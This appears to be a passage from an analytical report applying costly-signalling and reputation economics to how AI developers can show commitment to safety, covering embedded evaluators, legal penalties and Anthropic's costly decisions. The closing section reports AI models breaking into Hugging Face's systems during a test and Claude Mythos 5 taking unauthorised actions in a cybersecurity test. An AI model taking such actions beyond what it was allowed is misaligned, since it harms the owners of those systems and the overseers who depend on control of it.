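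Once it does that, it also handles half of its reports wrongly and is worth no more to the audience than an opportunist. The audience can work this out, so it refuses to trust it from the start. The same applies to any reputation below 1/2, since one cut would take it below 1/3. The audience therefore requires a reputation of at least 1/2. But then a developer below 2/3 is one cut away from losing trust, so the requirement rises to 2/3, then 4/5, 8/9 and so on. If the relationship is long enough, no reputation short of certainty is sufficient.

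The well-meaning developer in this example is not committed in the strict sense, because it gives up the right action to keep its audience's trust. A strictly committed developer would cut the passage anyway, which would keep the information safe but lose the audience's trust after a few reports.

Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided if every party takes a long view. A regulator that expects to deal with the developer for years might tolerate a few suspicious cuts because it will benefit from honest reports later. Limiting how much the audience remembers is less useful. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, the market still collapses when customers remember many past periods, and if they remember only a few, they never learn enough to change their decisions. Letting someone the audience trusts read the missing passages helps more.

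### Journalists and business customers as monitors

Journalists can do some of this reading. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation by the news site Vox, which found that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage.

In this model, developers choose whether to build safe products, and users choose whether to adopt them. Users can trust everybody, trust nobody, pay for a news source that investigates, or follow a free one whose recommendations are no better than chance. Strategies that do well spread through each population. In simulations, safe development and adoption can take hold without any government regulation, but they collapse if the investigations are too inaccurate, or if either investigating or building safely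 costs too much.

If all users follow a source that is right with probability *r*, a safe developer wins a customer with probability *r* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *r*. Safety is therefore worth paying for only if it costs less than 2*r* − 1 times the value of a customer. At 90% accuracy, an opportunist will spend up to 80% of a customer's value on safety, and at 60% accuracy only 20%. If no journalist can investigate a precaution, accuracy is 50% and it will spend nothing on that precaution.

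Under these payoffs, it also makes sense for users to pay for good journalism only while some developers are unsafe. If nearly all were safe, a user would do better to cancel the subscription and adopt every AI system. Developers would then risk less by cutting corners, so users who monitor them only when worried will tend to stop too early.

People harmed by a model's mistakes often don't know which company trained it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots run on the same model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, it hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's. The provider gains from a safer model only because the agencies will pay more for access to it.

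That payment may not cover the provider's costs. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider 6 and save the agencies 10. If the provider can bargain for only half of the savings, it gets 5 and doesn't make the improvement, even though the industry as a whole would have gained. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest for this reason, while competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximise their joint profits. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard raises safety investment, but a strict one also cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

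The paper assumes that the provider's own name is safe, which fits an anonymous supplier better than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models people know by name. It also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Its main lesson for imitation is that a business customer will press a developer to fix faults that embarrass the customer, but has much less reason to ask how the developer guards its model weights.

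### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. They would check that it was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

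By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic's offices and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though it can still remove confidential information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some details secret because they would help malicious actors and others because they are commercially sensitive.

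This kind of access can let outsiders check the precautions in the lower rows of the table above. METR lists an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that no outsider could have found by reading a system card.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives the clearest example of what inside access adds. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty.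 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers know about the difference only because Anthropic showed METR the private text and METR was free to disagree in public.

Evaluators' access to information grows faster than their ability to share it. For an earlier review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing. METR's next assessment lasted eleven weeks and drew on about 15 interviews and a great deal of internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic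 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said that the missing information could help other developers move faster. A committed developer could have that reason, but an opportunist would also give it. In the redaction example, readers could not tell the two apart. Here, METR could read the evidence, state its conclusions, and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers must now trust METR instead, by its own account "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, also acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

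Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to justify that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR took no payment for the assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which shows that it can embarrass the company, though it still can't make the company do anything.

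METR has been open about the compromises it made in its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave at any point without the public knowing. This suits an imitator especially well, because a public departure would itself lower its reputation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also says that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

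OpenAI's arrangements are narrower in some respects. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge, and in November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that they have less access than an employee. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

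METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That is probably the most important run to examine, but the multitask problem applies here too. A developer that knows which run the evaluators will inspect can assign its most careful people to it. If evaluators could choose a run without notice, the developer would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

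Inside access matters most when a developer faces an unusually tempting gain that outsiders can't see, as in the earlier example of a hidden stake. An evaluator who sees that a model is far more valuable than outsiders realise could warn them in time, as long as the developer can't end the evaluator's access first. Amodei now proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which could prevent the developer from doing so.

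## What makes a costly action hard to imitate?

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation. An opportunistic developer would spend as much if it expected the resulting trust to be worth more. An action shows that a developer is committed to safety only if it costs more than an opportunistic developer would pay but no more than a committed one would.

### Spence's condition

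The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but a level *y* of it costs the more productive group *y*/2 and the other group *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

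Suppose that level is 1.2. The less productive workers would end up with 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 if they went to school and 1 if they didn't, so they stay away. The productive workers end up with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 if they go, so they do. Employers then find that the schooled workers are the productive ones. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts the groups this way. If schooling cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

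Suppose that extra trust is worth 10 to an AI developer of either type. Both types will pay for a publicity campaign about safety if it costs 6, and neither will if it costs 12.

By contrast, granting outside inspectors a permanent right to enter and publish costs the opportunist more than the committed developer. Each type pays 6 to run the inspections. The opportunist also loses the 6 it had planned to gain later by breaking the trust of its existing customers, because the inspectors would prevent that. Its total cost is therefore 12, and only the committed developer takes the action.

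| Action | Committed developer: gain, cost | Opportunist: gain, cost | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity campaign | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | both |
| Campaign at twice the price | 10, 12 | 10, 12 | neither |
| Permanent inspection | 10, 6 | 10, 12 | committed developer only |
| Permanent inspection with a blind spot | 10, 6 | 16, 12 | both |

In the last row, the new trust gives the opportunist another chance to cheat where the inspectors can't look, and that chance is worth 6. Trust is then worth more to the opportunist than to the committed developer, which is a common problem with signals of this kind.

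Proving one's quality can also leave everyone worse off. If half of the workers in Spence's model are productive and nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. If schooling reveals who is productive, the productive workers get 1.4 after the cost of schooling and the others get 1. But if only 10% are productive, the average wage is 1.1, so the productive workers gain by going to school. Similarly, a committed developer has most to gain from costly proof of its commitment when its audience is sceptical.

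A costly action also works as a signal only if the audience knows to look for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for Spence's Nobel Prize, describes a second equilibrium in which employers think schooling is no sign of productivity and pay everyone the average, so nobody has a reason to study. An AI developer would similarly gain no trust from an expensive precaution that customers and regulators had never heard of.

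The absence of a signal doesn't prove bad intentions either. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices if their competitors don't adopt them. In the example above, if competition raised the cost of inspection from 6 to 11, a developer that valued trust at 10 would refuse inspection, whatever its motives.

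### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can show that it means a threat. It can incur a sunk cost, which it won't get back whatever it does next, or it can tie its hands by making it more costly to back down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these differ in whether the state bears the cost now or later, and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal.

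| Kind | When the developer pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | now | no | building a large testing facility |
| Installment cost | later | no | monitoring the use of its models every year |
| Tied hands | later | yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | publicly promising to test every model |
| Reducible cost | now | yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | leaving a deposit with a third party |

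*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this scheme to AI. One of its examples of a reducible cost is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. This resembles Quek's example of a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but would make a war less costly. A developer that has built good tools for examining its models has already paid for part of its future testing, so it can keep a promise to test at lower cost.

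The report also compares the system card OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model and Anthropic's decision to delay its Claude chatbot. Researchers found the system card useful, but CSET considers it less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already pushed competitors to hurry. Google, for example, created a fast track through its internal reviews. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET describes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and thinks the delay made its safety commitments more credible. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared.

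Under Spence's condition, the lost revenue counts as a signal only if an opportunist would have been less willing to give it up. One reason to think so is that a developer that wanted to avoid setting off a race valued the delay itself, which made up for part of the lost revenue, while an opportunist would have gained only good publicity. But the difference in willingness may have been small, since nobody knew before ChatGPT how much a chatbot would earn.

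A developer can stop incurring installment costs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Quek notes that a signaller may need to tie its hands before anyone believes that it will keep incurring these costs. The temptation to stop grows as the costs rise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive.

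Rising costs can also help outsiders tell a committed developer from an opportunist, if they can see whether a precaution is still running. According to *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. An opportunist would be among the first to drop a precaution that expensive.

### What persuades people

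In 2017, Quek tested how convincing people find each kind of signal. The participants, 1,707 American adults, read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each learned that the threat involved one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

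| Cost of the signal | Sunk | Tied hands | Installment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more persuasive than a free one. Only reducible costs persuaded people at the low level as well. The wording differed between the experiments, so the columns are not directly comparable, and a threat of war differs greatly from a company's promise to be careful. Still, the results suggest that a developer gains little credibility from a token precaution.

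People can also misjudge how much a costly action reveals. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) found that people trusted a promise more often when it had taken more effort to send, although the senders of such promises were not significantly more trustworthy. An earlier experiment by Quek found the opposite problem. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it. An audience may therefore reward an imitator for an action that reveals nothing and overlook one that is informative.

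### After the stakes rise

A signal sent today has to remain informative if the developer later gets a much bigger chance to profit from a breach. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs can't do this in their model of states, and the argument carries over to companies. Suppose that losing the audience's trust would cost a committed developer and an opportunist 5 each, and that the opportunist also expects to gain 100 by breaking that trust later. Only a signal that cost more than 105 would deter the opportunist, but the committed developer would pay at most 5 to keep the audience's trust. The opportunist will always pay more than the committed developer because it has more to gain from being trusted. The same applies to installments that the developer must pay whatever it does.

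Tied hands and reducible costs don't separate the types in Patell and Guest's basic model either, but they can deter a breach. If the penalty for a breach exceeds the gain from it, the audience doesn't need to know the developer's type.

The trust game shows how much each kind of cost helps. In the earlier example, an opportunist with a reputation of 10% faces one unusual stage followed by ten ordinary ones. It acts safely if the extra payoff from a breach in the unusual stage is below 8.

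| What the developer has done | Stake up to which an opportunist acts safely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Spent 20 on safety in the past | 8 |
| Agreed to pay 2 more in installments, whatever happens | 8 |
| Agreed to pay 2 more, but only until it breaks trust | about 6 |
| Made a promise that would cost it 20 to break | 30 |
| Left a deposit of 20 that it would forfeit by a breach | 30 |
| Made a breach impossible | no limit |

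With a penalty of 20 at risk, the developer never gains by breaking trust in an ordinary stage, so the audience trusts it to the end. The ten later stages are then worth 10 instead of 8, so a breach would lose the developer 30 in total, including the penalty. That is still far too little to deter a breach if the stake rises to 100.

The promise and the deposit look equally good in the table, but the promise depends on other people being willing to impose the penalty, whereas someone else already holds the deposit. If customers have become dependent on the developer by the time the penalty is due, it may be 5 instead of 20.

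A good deposit would grow with the stakes. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. A company could adapt this idea by giving its cloud provider the right and the duty to cut off its computing power after an independent finding of a serious breach. The more capable its models became, the more it would probably stand to lose. But this would work only if the provider were willing to lose a large customer.

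Patell and Guest also discuss punishments that take effect without a new decision. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a "snapback" clause, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A developer's permission to run a model internally could likewise lapse unless evaluators renewed it. The developer would then need the evaluators' approval to continue, whereas at present an evaluator who objects has to persuade someone to act.

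Even a signal that perfectly separates committed developers from opportunistic ones reveals only a developer's present preferences. Patell and Guest show that a small chance of later change can make trust a mistake. If the audience loses 50 when it is betrayed and 5 when it refuses to trust, it does better not to trust once there is more than a 10% chance that a committed developer will become opportunistic. Penalties and deposits, however, still bind a developer after its managers change.

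### Removing the option to defect

Patell and Guest call an action a foreclosure guarantee if it makes a later breach extremely difficult or impossible. For AI, they consider systems that lack a dangerous capability and systems that have it but refuse to use it, even when their operator asks. In the second case, a company might train its models to refuse to help anyone, including its own executives, seize power.

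Of these signals, only a guarantee of this kind automatically makes an opportunist give up more as the stakes rise. If it rules out a breach worth 6, the opportunist gives up 6, and if the same breach becomes worth 100, the opportunist gives up 100. The committed developer gives up nothing it wanted. An opportunist may accept the guarantee anyway if trust is valuable enough, but then it can't do the harm the audience was worried about.

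Each version is hard to build. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can easily remove the training that makes it refuse. Outsiders would have to check the known models and be sure that no secret ones existed. A model without dangerous abilities could still help to invent something dangerous. The guarantee would also have to cover every successor, and a mechanism that locked in behaviour across generations could lock in a mistake or serve somebody with bad intentions.

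The developer also controls what happens after training. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic said in the system card for its Fable model that it would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this practice, which was meant to enforce its terms of service, but Forethought concludes that training targets alone can't guarantee how a model will behave once it is running. Publishing a document about a model's values therefore doesn't prevent the developer from making the deployed model behave differently.

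Unlike a dominant state, a company can also bind itself with a contract that a court will enforce. It could give an outside body the sole right to approve certain uses of its models, on terms its board couldn't revoke. This would be weaker than making a breach technically impossible, but much easier for outsiders to check.

### The precedent of monetary policy

Economists have also applied the reputation models to a government's promise to keep inflation low. A government can gain briefly from unexpected inflation, because wages are already fixed and companies hire more people. Once people expect the inflation, the gain disappears and only the higher prices remain.

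In *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), David Backus and John Driffill adapted Kreps and Wilson's model to this problem. In a simple version, a soft government gets 1 from unexpected inflation, −1 from expected inflation, 0 if inflation is neither expected nor created, and −2 if it is expected but not created. A tough government never creates inflation. The soft one copies it for a while because it benefits when people expect low inflation.

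If the prior probability that the government is tough is 10%, the soft government holds inflation at zero exactly as often as the opportunist acts safely in the 20-stage trust game.

A tough government does badly in the final phase. People expect inflation with a probability of 20% when four periods remain and 50% in each of the last three, but the government delivers none. Employers have agreed to wages that assumed some inflation, so they hire fewer people. Robert Barro's *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986) compares a policymaker that can bind itself to low inflation with one that can't, and again the public's doubts hurt the trustworthy policymaker.

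In these models the tough government does nothing to distinguish itself. John Vickers's *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986) lets it do so by choosing lower inflation than it otherwise would. Suppose there are two periods. Each government loses half the square of the inflation rate and gains from every point of inflation above what people expected. The soft government gains 4 a point and the tough one 2, so without a reason to signal, the soft government would choose 4% inflation and the tough one 2%.

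If people decide after the first period that the government is tough, they expect 2% inflation in the second period instead of 4%. This raises the soft government's payoff by 8 and the tough one's by 4. Choosing 2% in the first period would lower the soft government's payoff by only 2 compared with its favourite rate of 4%, so it would imitate a tough government that chose 2%, and people could not tell the two apart. Choosing 0% would lower the soft government's payoff by 8, which cancels the whole gain, but would lower the tough government's by only 2. So the tough government chooses 0% and the soft one chooses 4%.

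The soft government gains twice as much as the tough one from looking tough, but it loses four times as much from the sacrifice. Burning money wouldn't prevent imitation, because a given sum costs both governments the same.

### Overshooting by an AI developer

An AI developer could do the equivalent by taking more precautions than it thinks the risks require. Suppose a committed developer believes a new model needs two months of testing before release, while an opportunist would prefer none. If the delay differs from a developer's preference by d months, that developer loses d²/2, and trust is worth 8 to both.

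A delay of two months costs the opportunist 2, so it copies the committed developer. At four months its cost is 8, and imitation stops being worthwhile. The committed developer pays 2 for the extra two months, which it considers unnecessary. The price rises quickly as trust becomes more valuable:

| Value of trust to either type | Delay at which the opportunist gives up | Cost to the committed developer |
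|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 months | 2 |
| 32 | 8 months | 18 |
| 128 | 16 months | 98 |

If a later chance to break trust makes being trusted worth 32 to the opportunist but only 16 to the committed developer, the committed developer is no longer better off proving its commitment. It would have to delay for eight months, losing 18 to gain 16.

Overshooting also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Users wait longer for a useful product, and a less careful competitor may take the lead. Redundant tests take engineers away from work that outsiders can't see, such as securing the model weights. An audience may also misread a long delay, because it doesn't know how much testing the developer thought necessary. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to publish a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while limiting access to selected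 partners. That decision could be overshooting, or it could be what the company thought the model's hacking abilities required.

The monetary example suggests choosing precautions that would be especially burdensome for an opportunist. A month's delay would probably cost both types about the same revenue. Giving evaluators access to internal messages is somewhat inconvenient for an honest developer, but a developer with something to hide could lose far more.

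### Making false claims expensive

A company can say at no cost that it has run all the tests its policy requires, so honest and dishonest developers will both say it. Legal penalties can make the claim more expensive for liars. Suppose the claim wins trust worth 10, the penalty for a false claim is 50, and the authorities catch 30% of liars. A liar then expects to pay 15 and does better by staying quiet. An honest developer with a 2% risk of a mistaken penalty expects to pay 1, so it still makes the claim. If the authorities catch only 10% of liars, a liar's expected penalty falls to 5 and both kinds of developer make the claim.

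California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which is $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. If a false claim would help such a company win a contract worth $100 million in profit, one Californian fine couldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above one in nine.

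Requiring companies to publish is important, as well as punishing them for lying. A law that only punished false statements would encourage cautious lawyers to cut system cards and make policies vaguer, and an opportunist could then say nothing without standing out.

A developer might also try to signal commitment by asking for strict laws, but this is informative only if the laws would bind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the obligations in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI form a sequence rather than a list, and that the framework's third-party audits and comparable transparency reports depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. If those prerequisites are never met, a company gives up little by supporting the framework. An established company might also favour rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals.

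Securities law gives investors a reason to check a company's claims. When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document, generally without proving intent to deceive. Damages depend on investors' losses, so a company that raised $81.3 billion, as Anthropic did, could owe far more than any Californian fine. But a false statement of fact, such as a claim to have completed a test, is much easier to challenge in court than a statement of ideals like Amodei's remark about an obsession with safety, which would be difficult to disprove. Investors also sue over their own losses, so harm to the public concerns them only if it lowers the share price.

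The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

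The inquiries don't show that either company deceived anyone. In the model, they mainly raise the chance of catching a liar, because the commission can demand documents that embedded evaluators see only with the company's permission. But the penalty may come late, because the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception under its general powers. It can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 order on users' privacy.

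All these penalties are limited, because a court can't collect more than a company owns. A lie that would bring in $1 billion therefore puts much more at risk for a company worth $500 billion than for one close to insolvency, which has almost nothing left to lose.

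## Which costly actions have AI developers taken, and would an imitator have taken them?

On 21 October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that, in Amodei's view, had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). The list was a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of an AI bill it had drafted. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and named nine things it had done in the past year that fit poorly with its claims.

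Under Spence's condition, those costs are evidence of commitment only if an opportunist would have been less willing to bear them. For each decision, we need to know what the developer gave up, who could see the decision, whether the developer could undo it, and what an opportunist would have gained by doing the same. Four of Amodei's nine decisions involved turning away or restricting customers.

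### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. It did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. In the months between, it gave access only to a few partner organisations that defend computer systems. Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales but wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

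The company kept part of that lead, because a developer can still use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

Outsiders could see the restriction only from April, when Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, so they couldn't credit the company for the weeks before that. The restriction was also easy to undo, and Anthropic lifted it after four months.

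An opportunist would have had several reasons to delay the release. Criminals using the model could have damaged the company's reputation and exposed it to lawsuits. A developer short of chips would have had to ration access anyway. A model too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of free publicity.

An imitator would also have had to worry about the government. In mid-June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If officials reacted this way to models with safeguards, they might have been harsher in February about models with weaker safeguards. The order probably also reduced Anthropic's sales, but Anthropic did not choose it, so the lost sales are not evidence of its type.

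These reasons would explain a restricted launch of a few weeks better than one of four months. A lead in AI doesn't last long, and by October Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. An opportunist would probably have opened access sooner, with weaker safeguards.

### Strict biology filters

According to Amodei, Anthropic's models refuse so many biology questions that biologists joke about it and rivals sometimes use it as a selling point against the company. He says Anthropic adopted its biology filters after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people with dangerous biology, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons.

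Customers can check this precaution every day because they run into the refusals. Anthropic could loosen the filters overnight, but they would notice.

An opportunist would also lose from a biological attack, but less than the public would. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict filters cost a developer $30 million a year in sales. Without them, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs the developer $10 billion and the public $1 trillion. The developer's own expected loss is $10 million a year, less than the filters cost, so an opportunist would drop them. A committed developer would also count the public's expected loss of $1 billion a year and keep the filters.

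The result changes as the developer becomes more valuable. If the same attack would cost the developer $40 billion, the developer's own expected loss is $40 million a year, and an opportunist would keep the filters too. Anthropic's strictness was therefore better evidence of commitment when the company was small than it is now that its market value exceeds $1 trillion.

Rivals with looser filters may care less about the risk, or may think stricter filters prevent very little. Outsiders would need to see the detailed trial results to know which.

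### Chinese-controlled customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies are based. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, a large amount for a company whose annualised revenue (current rate of sales, projected over a year) was then about $5 billion.

The policy is public, but outsiders can't easily see how well Anthropic enforces it against customers who buy through subsidiaries or resellers. The company could also reverse it at any time.

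An opportunist would have had two good reasons to cut off Chinese AI companies, as Anthropic did. Those companies can train their own models on Claude's answers, so cutting them off protects Anthropic's lead. The policy also suits American politicians who want to slow China's progress in AI. Whether it makes AI safer depends on whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei has argued for years that it would be, and a developer could sincerely believe that, but one that only wanted to hold back its competitors would have said the same.

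Amodei also listed Anthropic's support for export controls on AI chips. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was dropping its support at the time, so developers evidently disagree about whether the controls are good for business.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In February 2026 the Department of War wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department said it would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. That label usually goes to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and it pressured military contractors to drop Claude as well.

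The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, but in March Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions might cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The actual loss is hard to estimate because the company grew so fast. By the end of October its annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. At that rate, $200 million is less than one day's sales, though it would have been a much larger share of revenue in February.

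This was the most visible of the four decisions, because both sides argued in public. Anthropic could have given in at any time, but it could not lift the designation by itself.

Other developers faced a similar choice. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits are as strong as OpenAI said, Anthropic might have kept both its principles and the contract by negotiating differently. If they are weaker, OpenAI's agreement is the kind an opportunist would have signed.

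Anthropic's refusal is the decision on Amodei's list that is hardest to explain as imitation. The company did gain something from it, as its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. Giving in would also have been embarrassing, since Anthropic had publicly named the uses it would not allow. But an opportunist could hardly have counted on a surge of new users, and would have risked losing far more than a single contract.

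It is evidence about limits on how customers use a model, and may not apply to precautions in training one. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, places the Pentagon's designation and a weakening of Anthropic's own safety pledge in the same six months.

### Laws, reports and shares

None of Amodei's remaining four decisions turned customers away. Anthropic supported SB 53, the California transparency law, when regulating AI was politically unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Both positions angered some powerful people. But a law binds rivals too, and a proposal places little burden on the company that makes it unless it passes.

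Anthropic publishes long risk reports and system cards. They take a lot of work and have exposed the company to criticism, such as METR's disagreement with its August risk report. An opportunist would also publish reports, though probably less candid ones.

The last was a contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If this means 5% of all the company's shares, it was worth about $55 billion at the offering price, far more than any other item on the list. In Quek's terms it is a sunk cost, because Anthropic doesn't get the shares back by behaving well. It can still distinguish a safety-committed developer from an imitator if they value the money differently, since an owner who cares about the fund's purposes loses less by giving to it than one who only wants to be rich. The gift is weaker evidence if Anthropic's managers can influence how the fund spends the money, and a generous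 developer may still be careless about safety.

### Pausing after an accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models attacked real computer systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute.

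Neither company said how much its pause cost. Outsiders learned of both pauses from the companies themselves and could not check how much training had stopped.

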